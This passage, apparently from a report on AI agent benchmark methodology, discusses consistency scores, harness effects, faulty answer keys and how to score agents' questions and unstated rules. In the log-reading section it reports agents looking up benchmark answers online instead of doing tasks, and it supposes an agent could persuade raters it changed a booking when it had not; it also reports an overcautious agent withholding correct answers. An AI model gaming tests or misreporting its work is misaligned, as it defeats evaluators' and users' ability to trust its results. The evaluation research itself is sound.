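Mistakes by the simulated user distort a measure of consistency more than they distort an average. Kirmayr and colleagues manually checked GPT-5's failures over five runs of each task and found 41 user errors, in roughly 3–4% of runs. Those errors were the only reason GPT-5 did not pass all five runs on 18 of the 240 tasks, or 7.5%. The researchers inspected only failures, so they would have missed any user errors that helped the agent.

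At Princeton University, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of general assistants. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Agents varied between runs even when the researchers turned off random sampling where they could. Small rounding differences on shared servers can change the course of a run.

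Rabanser and colleagues combined three qualities into a measure of reliability: consistency, robustness (such as giving the same result when someone rephrases the request), and how well an agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Part of that lag comes from how consistency is defined. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 in consistency, although most users would prefer the improved agent. The finding about rephrasing is easier to interpret. Most agents coped well when tools failed at random, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. A test that uses one wording per task can't detect this. Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each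 benchmark, and they note that a different harness could give different results.

### The same model in another harness

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5 scores 33.9% in the Mini-SWE-Agent harness and 49.6% in Codex, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). These scores come from public leaderboard entries that may also differ in other settings, so the harness may not account for the full 16-point gap.

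*Harness-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses by running models in them on the same workflows. It labels the tasks by what they demand, such as coordinating tools or recovering from errors. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), it found that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of harness. This is plausible, since a strong model can work around a confusing tool description. But in ShellBench, the test of everyday tasks in cluttered folders, the harness mattered at least as much among the five strongest models as for a typical model.

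*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the particular combination of the two, and differences between repeated runs. Averaging across models can hide the effect of the combination. In AM-BENCH, the same switch of harness helped one model about as much as it hurt another, so the average of the two would show almost no change.

The best harness also depends on whether the user can check the result and try again. On AM-BENCH's incomplete requests, Huang and colleagues found that agents solved 36.1% of tasks at least once in three runs in Codex, compared with 28.1% in NullClaw, so a user who can check and retry would do better with Codex. But agents solved 9.7% of tasks all three times in Codex and 12.1% in NullClaw, so a user who can't might prefer NullClaw.

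How often an agent asks questions also depends on the harness, so a claim that a model "rarely asks" should name the harness. In the same experiment, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex presents asking the user as an explicit option.

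### Wrong answer keys and misleading successes

An automatic check can score an agent wrongly if the answer it expects is wrong. A 2025 audit found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong expected results and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore excluded those tasks and compared the results for the remaining 26 with those for all 50.

Every agent was more accurate on the 26 clean tasks. Safety scores and the match between confidence and success also improved for nearly all of them. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident when it solves a task correctly and says it is confident. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so faulty grading doesn't explain why agents vary from run to run. The clean tasks may be easier than the others, in which case some of the gain in accuracy is unrelated to grading.

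People often disagree with the automatic grade as well. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the runs scored as successes. This doesn't establish which grade was right. The participants judged the conversation rather than the final database, so an agent could persuade them that it had changed a booking when it hadn't. The researchers also used the version of τ-bench with the known errors.

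Some problems appear only in a run's logs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs and used language models to help read the logs for four of their nine benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. Others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card. The researchers also dropped one τ-bench harness after discovering that leaked data had invalidated its results.

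Reading the logs can also uncover undeserved failures. One benchmark includes an instruction not to guess, which made Claude Opus 4.1 more cautious and lowered its accuracy. The agent sometimes found enough information to answer correctly but didn't answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

### What to report, and what designers dispute

A user who wants to know what a score means for their own work needs more than the score. A well-designed suite should report:

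- how many candidate tasks the designers discarded and why, with results for complete requests from new runs after the selection;
- how many tasks each agent solved always, sometimes and never, over at least three runs;
- the exact harness and the date of the test, because some providers replace the model behind a service without notice;
- how often the simulated user made mistakes, and how often they changed the result;
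- who checked the answer key, and what they found in the logs;
- the cost, since a cheaper model may do equally well (o4-mini matched GPT-5's 30% on one scientific benchmark at about a fifth of the cost).

Most test suites would be too expensive to repeat in full with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. Princeton University's *Key Findings* also recommends repeating tests regularly, in case an agent gets worse without anyone noticing.

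Benchmark designers disagree about how to score the questions an agent asks the user. HiL-Bench lowers an agent's score for irrelevant questions, while CAR-bench fails an assistant that asks the driver something it could have looked up. LHAW reports the gain per question and leaves readers to weigh that gain against the interruption. AM-BENCH usually gives no credit for stopping to ask. The right choice depends on the user, since a driver in traffic has less patience for questions than an accountant at a desk.

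Benchmarks also differ in how they score mistakes that the agent corrects. LOCA-bench checks only the final files, but CAR-bench fails an assistant that opens the wrong car window and then closes it, because the movement could distract the driver. Checking only the final state is usually enough for a spreadsheet, but not for a payment or an email.

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether to judge agents by rules they weren't given. AM-BENCH applies every restriction in the complete request, including any the agent never saw. τ-bench and CAR-bench give the agent their policies in writing. UnderSpecBench doesn't always state the limits on an action, but it bases them on documented incidents and known tool behaviour, so a careful operator would expect many of them. Ji and colleagues accept that the narrowest permissible action may be debatable in a few tasks.

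A test suite could record the harm whenever an agent breaks an unstated rule, but count it against the agent only if the agent could have discovered the rule or asked about it. Such violations are worth counting because a user who forgot to say that some files were private is harmed as much when the agent opens them as a user who did say so, and a thoughtful assistant might have hesitated. But if nothing in the request or the files hinted at the rule, breaking it isn't evidence of carelessness, and penalising it would mostly teach agents to avoid harmless actions. Suppose a user wants to check an expense report before it goes out but doesn't say so, and the agent sends it. The agent would be at fault if the company policy in the mailbox required a review, or if the user was available to answer a question.
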